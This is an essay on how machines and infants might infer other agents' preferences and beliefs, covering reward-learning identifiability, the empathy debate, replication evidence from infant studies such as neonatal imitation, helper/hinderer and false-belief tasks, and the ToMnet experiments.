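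A simulator can infer what someone wants by trying out pretend wants until one of them would lead the simulator to act as that person did. This uses the simulator's whole planner, including its weaknesses. The noisily rational rule can't represent a woman who wants to eat salad but gives in to cake every afternoon, whereas someone who has often broken the same resolution may recognise her problem at once. A simulator who has never been tempted by cake would need to know how she differs from him, and he can't learn that by simulating.

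### The blindfold experiments

Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tested whether infants use their own experience to interpret someone else. One-year-olds tend to follow the gaze of an adult in a blindfold, as though she could see through it. In the experiment, 32 infants played a game for about seven minutes in which a black cloth repeatedly blocked their view of a toy. Another 32 played the same game with a cloth that had a window cut in it, and 32 more only handled the cloth on a table.

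An adult then put on a black blindfold and turned towards one of two objects, four times. Each time, an infant scored 1 for looking first at the object she faced, −1 for looking first at the other, and 0 for looking at neither. Total scores averaged 0.12 for infants who had found that the cloth blocked their view, 0.69 for those who had looked through the window, and 0.56 for those who had only handled the cloth.

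By 18 months, infants usually don't follow a blindfolded adult's gaze. In a second experiment with 72 infants of that age, some played with a trick cloth that looked opaque but was easy to see through from close up. Their gaze-following scores averaged 1.04 on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.12 for infants who had played with an opaque cloth and 0.33 for those who hadn't looked through either. This result is more impressive than the first experiment's because the infants can't have seen such a cloth at home. The differences are modest, but Meltzoff and Brooks assigned infants to the groups at random, so the training is the most likely explanation.

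What the infants learned is less certain. They may have attributed their own experience of darkness to the adult, or learned only that you can't see through this particular cloth. Meltzoff and Brooks lean towards a more abstract reading, that infants learn how a viewer, a barrier and an object must be arranged for the viewer to see the object. In each case, the infant applies to the adult something it learned from its own experience of looking.

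A follow-up by Senju and colleagues, described in the Deric Bownds' MindBlog post *Do 18-month old humans have a theory of mind?* (2011), extended the test to beliefs. Infants watched a puppet take an object away while an actor was blindfolded. Infants who had worn an opaque blindfold themselves expected the actor to behave as though the object were still there, while those who had worn a trick blindfold they could see through did not. Attributing beliefs helps in inferring preferences, because a woman who doesn't know where the cake is may not take it, however much she wants it.

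Infants may not need their own experience to learn such things. Meltzoff and Brooks suggest that an infant might learn as much by watching a blindfolded adult fumble for objects. Researchers have had a similar dispute about how infants come to understand reaching. Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds Velcro mittens that made toys stick to their hands, and afterwards the infants seemed to notice which toy an adult was reaching for. Biro and Leslie got much the same effect by showing infants a Velcro-tipped rod that picked up toys. Gerson and Woodward (2013), in *Learning from their own actions*, then compared 30 three-month-olds who acted for themselves with 30 who only watched. Acting had an effect that watching didn't, but its benefit didn't extend far beyond the training. So infants can learn about others from their own experience, though what they learn at three months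 seems narrow.

### Does empathy come free?

Perhaps the infant projects because its brain has no easy way to avoid it. Beren Millidge proposes roughly this in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). On his account, much of the brain learns a world model, a compressed representation of what is going on. The brain also learns a reward model, which predicts how rewarding each situation will be. Nobody can experience every situation, so the reward model has to generalise from those already experienced.

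An efficient world model will represent eating cake in much the same way whoever is eating it. Separate concepts for "me eating" and "someone else eating" would need at least twice the storage and data. The representation of someone else eating cake is therefore close to one that came with a reward, so the reward model predicts a reward. Strictly speaking, this prediction is a mistake, and Millidge thinks it is the source of empathy. As evidence, he points out that people empathise more with those who resemble them, and that rats will give up food if pulling the lever for it shocks another rat. An evolved concern for relatives and allies would also explain both facts.

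Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that a child who mistakenly expected a reward when someone else ate would soon unlearn it. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may feel well disposed towards feta, but after the first bite the child has separate feelings about each. "Me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" are also easy to tell apart, because the child tastes the tofu only in the first case. Suppose a child's reward model predicts 0.5 when someone else eats, and the prediction moves a tenth of the way to zero each time no reward follows. After twenty of these times, it will be about 0.06.

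When Byrnes made this objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, with chocolate as his example, Millidge agreed that people often do lose empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where empathy survives, the brain may turn the mistaken signal into a real reward or punishment, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. But lasting empathy would then require an extra mechanism, much like the circuit Byrnes proposes.

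The dispute is about motivation, and a learner can infer what Ahmed wants without being glad when he gets it. Byrnes agrees that thinking about Ahmed eating tofu activates some of the same neurons as thinking about eating it yourself, and that this overlap lasts. He accepts that people simulate each other by default. Millidge goes further and expects any sufficiently capable world model to learn to represent other minds, since someone's thoughts help predict what they will do.

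Prediction alone wouldn't rule out the possibility that the woman at the lunch counter wants the opposite of everything she seems to want. A learner that reuses its own concept of wanting can rule this out. It knows from its own hunger that wanting food inclines it to seek food, and it assumes the same is true of her.

### When learner and person differ in kind

Infants don't project onto everything that moves. In an experiment that Meltzoff describes, 18-month-olds saw an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail because his hands slipped. They were then more likely to pull it apart themselves than infants who had seen no attempt. Other infants saw a mechanical device with pincers make the same movements and fail in the same way. They were no more likely to pull the toy apart than infants who had seen nothing, although infants did pull it apart after seeing the device succeed.

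The infants were right not to attribute goals to the device, which had none. An AI system that was equally cautious about things unlike itself might fail to see that people have goals. It could also recognise people's goals but assume that people pursue them the way it does. Suppose a robot chooses very reliably, with a β of 10, and assumes that everyone else does too. It sees the woman take salad at 7 lunches in 10 and infers that she values salad only 0.085 more than cake, a tenth of the difference it would infer with a β of 1. It concludes that she hardly cares what she eats, but she may care a good deal and be easily distracted.

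EMOTE, a method developed by Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, lets a machine infer another agent's goals from its own case. It assumes only that the two agents' goals are analogous. If the learner is attracted to green balls and the other agent pursues red balls in the same way, EMOTE treats red balls as playing the same role for the other agent as green balls do for the learner. It infers the other agent's reward function from the learner's own estimates of how good each action is. Behaviour alone could not guarantee a unique reward function, but EMOTE finds one because its programmers built in the assumption of analogy.

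Millidge recognises that an AI system in a data centre will have a very different life from ours, since it has no body and can be copied. A commenter on his essay worries that it would lack a "common currency" with people, such as the experience of pain. Millidge replies that it will almost certainly have a very good model of humans, but that whether it sees itself as close to them depends partly on how its training data portray AI systems. The system would learn its model of humans from data about people, and would draw little on its own experience.

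### Learning from many people

Someone who has watched a thousand customers at the lunch counter should understand the next one better than someone who has just arrived. Hierarchical Bayesian learning can formalise this. Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum illustrated it in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007) with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. You draw marbles from several bags and find that each bag holds only one colour. When you then draw a single blue marble from a new bag, you expect the rest to be blue. You couldn't have predicted the new bag's colour from the earlier bags, but you had learned from them that all the marbles in a bag share a colour.

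The learner makes guesses about each bag and about how bags vary, and each draw informs both. The same approach works with customers in place of bags. Suppose the learner finds that half the customers take cake nine times in ten and the other half take salad nine times in ten. When a new customer takes cake, the learner becomes 90% sure that she belongs to the first group, and expects her to take cake tomorrow with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. At another counter, every customer is equally likely to choose cake or salad each time, so seeing a new customer take cake leaves the prediction at 0.5. In both cases, the learner can work out from earlier customers how much one choice reveals, without being told.

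So far the learner has acquired only a prior about behaviour. To infer preferences, it has to separate each customer's behaviour into β and a reward difference, but the data still determine only their product. Reversing both signs leaves the product unchanged, and the learner can do this for every customer at once.

| Customer | Salads in 10 | Salad's lead if everyone's β is 1 | Salad's lead if everyone's β is −1 |
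|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 7 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 1 | −2.20 | 2.20 |

In the last column, people tend to pick what they like less, so Ann's seven salads indicate that she prefers cake, and Cara's nine cakes indicate that she prefers salad. Data from a thousand more customers would fit both columns equally well. The learner could discover a lot about how customers vary and still be as unsure as it was at the start about which column is right.

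One known preference can settle the question if the learner assumes that everyone's β has the same sign. Suppose the learner knows from a reliable source that Ann prefers salad. She usually takes salad, so her β must be positive, and the last column is wrong for Ben and Cara too. Without the same-sign assumption, the learner could accept that Ann's β is positive and still conclude that Cara chooses against her preferences. A hierarchical model can supply the assumption if it treats customers as variations on one type, but the data can't confirm it, because reversing only Cara's preferences and the sign of her β also changes no prediction.

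Programmers usually just stipulate that β is positive, as the formula behind RLHF does by setting it to 1. A child knows that it tends to reach for what it wants, so it might use itself as the known case, counting itself as one more customer whose preferences it knows.

Knowing the sign of β is enough only if β is the planner's only parameter. Suppose cake also tempts people, adding a pull T towards choosing it that is unrelated to what they want. With β at 1, Ann's choices now determine only R(salad) − R(cake) − T. Her reward for salad may exceed her reward for cake by 0.85 with no temptation, or by 2.85 with a temptation of 2. Watching more people doesn't help if everyone feels the same pull, because people who are tempted by cake behave just like people who want it more.

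Varying the situation helps somewhat. If Ann chooses salad more often when she orders a day ahead, the learner can measure how much the sight of the cake changes her choice, but it still has to decide which choice reflects what she wants. Most people would say the advance order does, at least if they have heard her complain about her diet. An economist might reply that she enjoys cake more when it is in front of her, so choosing it then also reflects what she wants.

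### What people say and write

Ann could also just tell the learner. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that language is necessary for "robust value alignment" between any two agents, human or artificial. He compares the problem to one in economics, where one party acts on behalf of another, as when a grocer picks a customer's online order. The customer wants fresh vegetables, but the grocer wants to get rid of the old ones, and the customer can't see what the grocer is doing. LaCroix argues that such problems arise mainly because one party knows something the other doesn't, that solving complicated ones requires a rich way to communicate information, and that language is uniquely rich.

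Language is rich because speakers can combine a limited number of words into unlimited messages. Ann can say, "Bring me salad unless the cake is fresh, and if I ask for cake after three o'clock, ignore me." A learner would need many lunches to notice the first pattern, and no number of lunches would justify ignoring her later requests for cake. LaCroix's argument is persuasive for wants this complicated, but it doesn't explain how the learner knows how to interpret the sentence.

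Speech is also behaviour, and it needs interpreting too. Ann may be joking, being polite, or saying what her doctor would like to hear. Her policy includes everything she would say in every situation, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to what she says as well as what she eats for lunch. In the mirror-image explanation of her behaviour, she wants cake but is bad at getting it and equally bad at reporting what she wants. Asking her whether she is sincere only produces another utterance to interpret. Davidson addressed this problem of interpretation with the principle of charity.

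The learner can check much of what people say. It can look at the counter to see whether "The salad is on the left" is true, for example, and speakers are usually right about such things. It would be odd if the same people became reliably wrong whenever they talked about their wants. This argument still assumes that people are about as truthful about themselves as about things the learner can check, but that assumption is modest and can be stated without describing a whole planner.

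Writers' judgements about other people's motives are more useful than reports of their own wants. Novels, court judgments, gossip and advice columns are full of such judgements, for example that she took the cake although she had meant to have salad, or that he said yes because he was afraid to say no. Each one separates what someone wanted from what got in the way. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, these judgements contain normative assumptions, which people have been writing down for thousands of years, mostly without knowing it.

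A language model learns by predicting text, and it would predict badly if it ignored how people tell a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose a woman in a story promises herself she will eat salad, then eats a slice of cake. The next sentence is more likely to mention regret than triumph. A model that predicts this has learned something about that distinction, though experiments are needed to show how much of it real models learn. If they learn it well, nobody has to write down a theory of human bias for them, and they don't need to resemble the people they learn from.

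The learner also picks up people's mistakes about each other. People are often too confident about each other's motives ("he only wants her money"), and Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians suggests that these judgements also vary by culture. A model trained on such judgements learns many ways of judging people. Something must still lead it to use those judgements when it serves Ann, rather than merely predict them.

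### Unfamiliar situations

Armstrong warns that a clickbait detector will do badly in unfamiliar situations. This applies here too, although he has a broad idea of what is familiar. He considers the Star Trek universe more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are mostly modern humans with a few exaggerated features, while people in seventh-century China thought about society and good behaviour in ways we would find very strange.

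When a reader asked how he knew that such systems would generalise badly, Armstrong compared them to early chess programs. Chess masters couldn't easily put their skill into a program, and the resulting programs couldn't play other games. This is an analogy with older software, and Armstrong agreed that an experiment would be worthwhile. His later work is about how a system could extend its concepts sensibly when circumstances change. One example, from the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), is a system that has a concept of a hot dog and is then given a new combination of sausage and bread.

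John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggests in *Alignment by Default* (2020) that human values may be a "natural abstraction", a concept that many different learners would form because it summarises the world efficiently. "Tree" is a good candidate, because knowing that something is a tree lets you predict a great deal about it. People who have never met therefore form much the same concept, and a machine might too. If human values are a concept of this kind, a capable learner would form it while learning to predict people, and a few examples could show it which of its concepts we meant. Millidge relies on the same idea when he supposes that a world model will have one concept of eating, whoever is eating.

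Wentworth presents this as a hypothesis. It fits Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem better than it may seem, because judgements about what people want are part of the world. Predicting that Ann's friends will hide the cake from her, for example, requires knowing what they think she wants. But a model with every want reversed would be just as efficient a summary, so the learner would still need examples to tell wanting from its opposite.

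Examples from ordinary life might also fit several natural concepts at once. What Ann tries to get, what she says she wants and what she would approve of on reflection are usually the same thing. Suppose a company offers a pill that would make her crave salad and forget she ever liked cake. She reaches for it, says she isn't sure, and would be delighted after taking it. Her friends disagree about whether she wants it, so a model that had learned to reproduce their judgements exactly would not give a settled answer either.

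## What studies of infants and children show

If people are born with assumptions about other minds, infants should show signs of these assumptions before they have had time to learn them. Infants can't say what they assume, so psychologists record what infants copy, what they reach for and where they look. Several of the best-known results come from small samples, and some have not been replicated in larger studies.

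### Do newborns imitate?

Meltzoff bases his "like me" hypothesis on an innate link between seeing an act and performing it. The main evidence for that link is that newborns seem to copy facial gestures.

In the first of two experiments reported in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates* (Meltzoff and Moore, 1977), six infants aged 12 to 17 days watched an adult push out his lips, open his mouth, stick out his tongue and move his fingers one after another. After each gesture he kept a blank face for 20 seconds while a camera recorded the baby. Students who didn't know which gesture the baby had seen judged which one it was copying. They picked each gesture most often when the baby had just seen it.

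The adult sometimes repeated a gesture in case the baby had missed it, so he might unwittingly have kept going until the baby happened to match him. The second experiment therefore had 12 infants, aged 16 to 21 days, suck a pacifier during the demonstration. The adult then stopped, took the pacifier out and waited two and a half minutes. The infants stuck out their tongues more after seeing the adult stick out his tongue than after seeing him open his mouth, and they opened their mouths more after seeing him open his. Excitement at a moving face would not explain why the response depended on the gesture.

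Meltzoff and Moore also considered whether parents had taught the gestures. They had found that parents who knew about the test practised with their babies beforehand, so they did not tell parents its purpose. Another possibility was a reflex in which seeing someone stick out their tongue makes a baby do the same. They thought this unlikely because the babies copied four different gestures.

In a much larger study published in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants on nine gestures, at four ages between one and nine weeks, and found that the infants copied none of them at any age. Meltzoff and twelve other researchers blamed the study's methods. They also reanalysed its data and concluded that the infants had copied one gesture, sticking out the tongue. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls the reanalysis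 "statistically liberal". It also reports that, among 71 of the infants followed over their first 18 months, those who had seemed to imitate more were no better later on at copying actions with objects, sharing attention or recognising themselves in a mirror, even on the more generous scoring.

Limiting the claim to one gesture also weakens the original argument. Meltzoff and Moore rejected a reflex as the explanation because the babies copied four gestures. If babies copy only tongue protrusion, a reflex could explain it, and so could a habit of sticking out the tongue at anything interesting. Neither explanation requires the baby to recognise that the adult is like itself.

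In *Does neonatal imitation exist?* (2021), Davis, Redshaw and colleagues combined 336 effect sizes from 26 papers on infants up to six weeks old. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.96. This means that the average infant made a gesture more often after seeing it than about three-quarters of infants would without seeing it. That is a large effect for infant research, but the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain.

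Researchers usually blame failures to find imitation on details of method, but their advice conflicts. Some say the baby must not see the experimenter's face before the test, while others say the two should get used to each other first. Davis and colleagues tested thirteen such details, including how long the adult performed the gesture and how the baby was held. None explained why studies disagreed, but the researchers' institution did, with six of the sixteen groups consistently finding imitation. However, many papers left out details, and more than half didn't say whether babies had already seen the experimenter's face, so the analysis could have missed an important difference in method.

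Davis and colleagues also found a pattern consistent with publication bias. Small, imprecise studies should overestimate the true effect in some cases and underestimate it in others. Here, several imprecise studies reported large positive effects, but there were no comparable studies with null or negative effects, perhaps because nobody published them. The team suggests that either newborns imitate under conditions nobody has identified, or they don't imitate and the average effect came from researchers' flexibility in analysing data. Several team members, including Oostenbroek, had run the 2016 study, which supplied 225 of the 336 effects. The team reports that including that study didn't significantly change the average.

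The average effect of 0.68 is unreliable because results vary with the institution that ran the study, and the studies missing from the literature probably found no imitation. Newborns may still imitate, but this evidence is too weak to support a theory of innate social understanding.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a character trying to climb a hill. Sometimes a helper pushed the climber up, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. Given a choice between the two, most of the infants reached for the helper. They also chose the helper over a neutral character, and a neutral character over the hinderer. To tell a helper from a hinderer, an infant has to notice what the climber is trying to do, so the experiment seemed to show that infants infer a goal from failed attempts and care whether others advance it.

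*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* suggests a simpler explanation, that infants may have been responding to conspicuous things in the videos other than the helping. The climber bounced when it reached the top, for example, and infants may have liked whichever character they associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that tested the bouncing against the direction of the climber's gaze. She found that infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber looking towards its goal.

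Other laboratories had trouble reproducing infants' preference for helpers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, with detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure. Sixteen chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

The largest test involved 37 laboratories on five continents, with Hamlin as a co-author. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports that 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months were tested and 567 were included in the analysis. When the character on the hill was trying to climb, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the margin of error is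 around six percentage points, so a preference held by most infants should have been easy to detect.

The study doesn't reliably support the objection that many of the infants hadn't watched closely enough. The original article reported that infants who had habituated to the scenes chose the helper or the upward pusher slightly more often than those who hadn't (53.29% against 49.21%), but Lucca, Yuen and Wang (2025) withdrew that claim in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*. The calculation had measured the effect of habituation only among infants who saw the lifeless object. When the researchers recoded the two versions so that the calculation averaged over both, the effect was no longer reliable, though the main result didn't change.

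### Five-day-olds

Hamlin also co-authored *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), which reported a result in the other direction. The researchers tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Catania. Each baby sat on a parent's lap while two videos played side by side for up to a minute, then again with the videos swapped. In both videos, a grey ball twice moved up a slope and slid back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one video and to the bottom in the other.

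The 18 babies who saw these videos looked at the helping for 45.6 seconds on average and at the hindering for 30.1. Another 18 saw videos in which the first ball lay still until the second one pushed it, and they showed no reliable preference overall. The team registered a repeat of the helping and hindering videos in advance, and 18 new babies gave almost the same result, 45.2 seconds against 28.2. The team also planned to repeat the second set of videos but could not, because Geraci moved universities and lost access to newborns.

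In a simpler experiment, one ball either approached another or backed away from it. Babies looked longer at the approach (44.5 seconds versus 25.1), but not when the other ball was lifeless.

Geraci and colleagues argue that five days is too short to learn to tell helping from hindering, and that babies can't have seen anything like it in the womb. That seems right, but it is less clear what the babies noticed. In the helping video the first ball tries to go up and then goes up, while in the hindering video it tries to go up but ends up going down. A preference for movements that agree would produce the same result. The comparison with a lifeless ball can't rule this out, because that ball makes no movement of its own for the push to agree with. The researchers accept that newborns may be responding to agents' alignment with one another and not to anything moral. They also suggest that the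 visual system may pick out such patterns, in which case a baby could tell the videos apart without thinking about what either ball wants.

In the first helping experiment, babies who saw the lifeless ball looked longer at the downward push during the first minute (22.8 seconds against 12.9). So newborns can look much longer at one video than the other for reasons unrelated to helping, and with 18 babies in a group it is hard to know what those reasons are.

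Evidence that five-day-olds notice helping seems to conflict with evidence that eight-month-olds don't choose helpers. Hamlin discussed this conflict in *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate. She also discussed her recent difficulty repeating classic findings in the laboratory, which she has not had online. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found that infants looked more at helpers, and it suggests two reasons why other studies have not found a preference for them. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, which gives a single either-or answer for each baby. Scenes in which a character helps another with a ball may also produce a larger effect than the hill scenes.

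The first reason could apply to the newborns, but the second can't, because they watched a simplified hill. The preference also can't simply develop late, a possibility that Lucca and colleagues leave open. Perhaps infants attend to helping from birth without preferring the helper. The newborn result may also be a fluke or an effect of the videos, despite the successful repeat. Repeating the study at a second hospital could settle that fairly cheaply. For now, the evidence for an innate liking for helpers is weak, and the evidence for an innate sensitivity to something about helping is interesting but comes from one team.

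### Goals and efficient action

The evidence that infants see actions as aimed at goals is older and stronger. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand repeatedly reaching for one of two toys until they lost interest. She then swapped the toys' positions, and the hand reached either to the same place for the other toy or to the other place for the same toy. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand took the other toy, even though it followed the same path as before. They did not look longer when a rod took the other toy.

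An infant who sees someone choose a bear over a ball expects her to reach for the bear again, wherever it is, which is close to what a preference learner has to infer. But the infants in Woodward's study had seen many hands grasp objects and few rods do so, so the difference in how they treated hands and rods may reflect experience. The mitten experiments with three-month-olds support this, since a little practice at picking up toys changed how infants saw other people's reaches.

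In 1995, György Gergely, Zoltán Nádasdy, Gergely Csibra and Szilvia Bíró tested whether infants assume that agents act efficiently. Twelve-month-olds watched a cartoon in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large one. In a control version, the circle made the same jump but the barrier wasn't in its way. The researchers then removed the barrier. Infants who had seen the circle jump over the barrier looked longer when it jumped again than when it went straight across, even though the straight path was new to them. Infants in the control group didn't. The first group seems to have expected the circle to take the shortest path available.

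These infants apparently assumed that anything that behaves like an agent acts efficiently. Circles have no faces or hands, so the infants were not just remembering how people move. The assumption is abstract, but they could still have learned it from experience. A one-year-old has watched people walk around furniture for a year and has crawled around it for some weeks.

### Knowledge and belief

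Children can usually answer questions about false beliefs correctly from around the age of four. In a typical test, a character puts an object in one box, and someone else moves it to another while the character is away. Younger children say that the character will look for the object where it really is.

From 2005, several experiments seemed to show that much younger children understand false beliefs. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman searched in the right place for a toy that she hadn't seen move, as though they expected her to get it wrong. In 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues used a stricter measure. They showed 25-month-olds a film and recorded where they looked before the woman in it acted. In the film, a puppet puts an object in one of two boxes while the woman watches. A phone distracts her, and the puppet moves the object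 to the other box and then takes it away. Two small doors light up to signal that she is about to reach through one of them. Most of the children looked at the door by the box where she would falsely believe the object was.

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tried to repeat this. In their first experiment, with 48 two- and three-year-olds, only seven of the 20 children with usable results looked first at the correct door. A second, preregistered experiment did not replicate the result in 78 children aged 25 months but did in 115 adults.

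The study excluded 28 of the first 48 children, nearly all because they failed to look at the correct door during practice films shown before the test. In these films, the object stayed put and the woman reached for it. A child who doesn't predict an ordinary reach can't show whether it understands beliefs, so the result is better evidence about the method than about two-year-olds. It still removes much of the evidence that they understand false beliefs. The experiment in which 18-month-olds seemed to draw on their own experience of a blindfold used the same kind of looking measure, so some of the same doubt applies to it.

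ManyBabies 2, a large collaboration of laboratories, then gave toddlers an easier task. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, an unrefereed preprint, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested only whether where people look depends on whether an agent knows where something is. It did for 703 adults but not for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Toddlers in pilot studies had, however, anticipated where an agent would go to reach its goal.

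In the pilot studies, toddlers could anticipate an agent's action from its goal but gave no sign of adjusting for what the agent knew. A toddler who doesn't make that adjustment could easily mistake a woman's failure to notice the cake for a dislike of it. The researchers don't claim that toddlers lack the concept of ignorance, since toddlers may have it but fail to use it quickly enough to guide their eyes.

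### Learning what someone else likes

Few infant studies test preferences directly. The best known is by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997). An experimenter tasted raw broccoli and crackers in front of children aged 14 and 18 months. With some children she acted delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and with others she did the reverse. She then held out her hand and asked for some food. Almost all the children preferred the crackers themselves. The 14-month-olds tended to give her crackers whichever food she had seemed to enjoy. The 18-month-olds tended to give her the food she had seemed to enjoy, even if it was broccoli.

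The younger children behaved as though others share their tastes, while the older ones took differences in taste into account. Repacholi and Gopnik took this as evidence that children discover between these ages that desires vary from person to person. If so, children start by assuming that others are like them and later learn to override that assumption. The 14-month-olds could also have failed for simpler reasons, such as paying attention only to the crackers.

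An 18-month-old could pass the broccoli task without knowing that tastes differ. The child might have linked the broccoli with a smile, and picked it up when the smiling woman asked for food. Or, as natural pedagogy would predict, the child might have taken her delight as a lesson that broccoli is good. Ted Ruffman and colleagues re-examined the task in 2018 and questioned whether it shows an understanding of subjective desire, so it is weak evidence that children have this understanding at 18 months.

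Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman (2010) tested whether children can infer a preference from choices alone, without smiles. Preschoolers watched a puppet take five toys of one kind from a box, and then chose a toy to give the puppet. The children tended to conclude that the puppet liked that kind of toy if it was rare in the box, but were much less likely to if the box held nothing else. In a second experiment, 20-month-olds made a similar distinction about a person.

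An example with invented numbers shows why this is sensible. If a box holds 20 ducks and 80 frogs, someone who takes five toys without looking will get five ducks about once in 5,000 tries. If it holds 80 ducks and 20 frogs, this will happen about one time in three. Five ducks are therefore strong evidence of deliberate choice if they come from the first box, but little evidence if they come from the second. The children took account of the options, as Jeon and colleagues say a reward learner must.

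From the statistics alone, the children could infer only that the puppet wasn't choosing at random. A puppet that always took what it liked least could also have picked out the rare ducks. The children handed over ducks and not frogs, so they must have assumed that people pick what they like. That assumption may be innate, but by 20 months they could also have learned it from their own experience of choosing or from what adults had told them about wanting and liking.

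### Signers of a new language

Experiments on ordinary children can't easily separate the effects of age from those of experience, but events in Nicaragua partly did. When new schools brought deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children created a sign language, which younger pupils then learned and enriched. The first pupils grew up with few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing.

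Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) gave false-belief tests to adults from the first group and to younger signers who had learned the richer language. The tests used picture stories and required very little language. The older signers did worse, despite many more years' experience of other people. When retested about two years later, the older signers used more signs for mental states and understood false beliefs better.

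So growing up and living among people may not be enough for someone to understand false beliefs. The groups were small, and the older signers might have improved because they had more conversation of every kind, not because they learned particular signs. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that the ability to reason about beliefs simply matures. It fits Heyes's proposal that people teach one another to read minds, and it supports the idea that a learner can get assumptions about people from language. It is weaker evidence about how people come to understand desires, since the test covered only beliefs.

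### Which assumptions appear early

The table sets these results, and those on faces, gaze and blindfolds, against the list of assumptions a learner might start with.

| Assumption | When there is fair evidence for it | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to faces and voices | At birth | A general visual bias might explain the interest in faces, and hearing begins in the womb |
| Some things have goals | By about six months | Practice at reaching changes what infants see in others' reaches |
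| Agents pursue goals efficiently | By 9 to 12 months, with hints at four | Infants have watched and felt many efficient actions by then |
| Agents have beliefs | Around four years | Earlier success has been hard to repeat |
| Others are like me | Around one year | Infants may learn about blindfolds without comparing themselves with anyone |
| Feedback is meant to tell me something | Perhaps six months | A shiver leads infants to follow a gaze almost as well as eye contact |

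There is good evidence that infants in their first year expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently. The simple noisily rational rule makes the same assumptions. It leaves out agents' beliefs, which, on present evidence, children take into account only much later. Infants therefore seem to begin with something like an ordinary reward learner's prior and to make some of the same mistakes.

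None of these findings shows that the prior is innate, because a six-month-old who has been awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,800 hours to watch people and learn what its own arms do.

Experimenters can separate innate abilities from learned ones by controlling what an animal sees from the moment it hatches. Geraci and colleagues cite work on chicks that had seen nothing before the test. Female chicks preferred moving figures of hens that faced each other to figures that stood back to back, and there are signs that they avoid an aggressor more than its victim. The chicks can't have learned these preferences by watching other chickens. Psychologists can't raise human babies this way, so at best they can test them in their first days, when babies sleep most of the time and can do little except look.

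## What machines learn about agents without being given it

Programmers, unlike psychologists who study infants, know what they built into a machine and what data they trained it on. They can also remove part of the design or the data, retrain the machine and see what it no longer learns. If a machine acquires an assumption about agents from data, that assumption doesn't have to be innate, though infants might still be born with it.

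### ToMnet

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict how simulated agents would move around small mazes containing coloured objects. ToMnet used an agent's behaviour in a few mazes to predict what that agent would do in a new one.

The researchers left out the usual assumption that agents are noisily rational, but they divided the network into three parts. One part summarises the agent's behaviour in earlier mazes, and another summarises its behaviour so far in the current one. The third combines both summaries with the maze's layout to make a prediction. This design builds in a distinction between an agent's lasting character and its present state of mind, but the network has to learn what to record about each.

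The simplest agents chose at random among five actions, each with its own fixed probabilities. In a steady population, almost every agent had one action that it nearly always took. In an erratic population, agents spread their choices more evenly. Suppose an agent steps left once. An ideal observer who knows the population should expect it to step left next time with probability

(α + 1) / (5α + 1)

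where α is 0.01 for the steady population and 3 for the erratic one. That gives 96% for a steady agent and 25% for an erratic one, compared with 20% for both before the first step. ToMnet came close to the ideal predictions after training on 1,000 agents from a population. It had learned from the population how much one action reveals, as the learner at the lunch counter did from earlier customers.

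Other agents each strongly preferred one of four objects and planned the best route to it. Before ToMnet had seen a new agent do anything, it predicted that the agent would move out of corners and would take an object if that was the only one within reach. The researchers then penalised a fifth of the agents so heavily for each step that these agents usually took the nearest object. If ToMnet saw an agent go a long way to reach an orange object, it predicted that the agent would seek orange again from any starting point. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet assigned a lower probability to the agent choosing the same one again.

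In the hardest test, agents could see only the five-by-five area around them. They had to visit a particular square before fetching their preferred object, and when they reached that square, the objects sometimes changed places. An agent that couldn't see the change headed back to where the object had been. ToMnet could see the whole maze, yet it learned to predict this mistake, even when its training data contained no such changes. It was imprecise about what the agents could see, and predicted that changes out of their sight would affect them a little. Toddlers have struggled with similar predictions.

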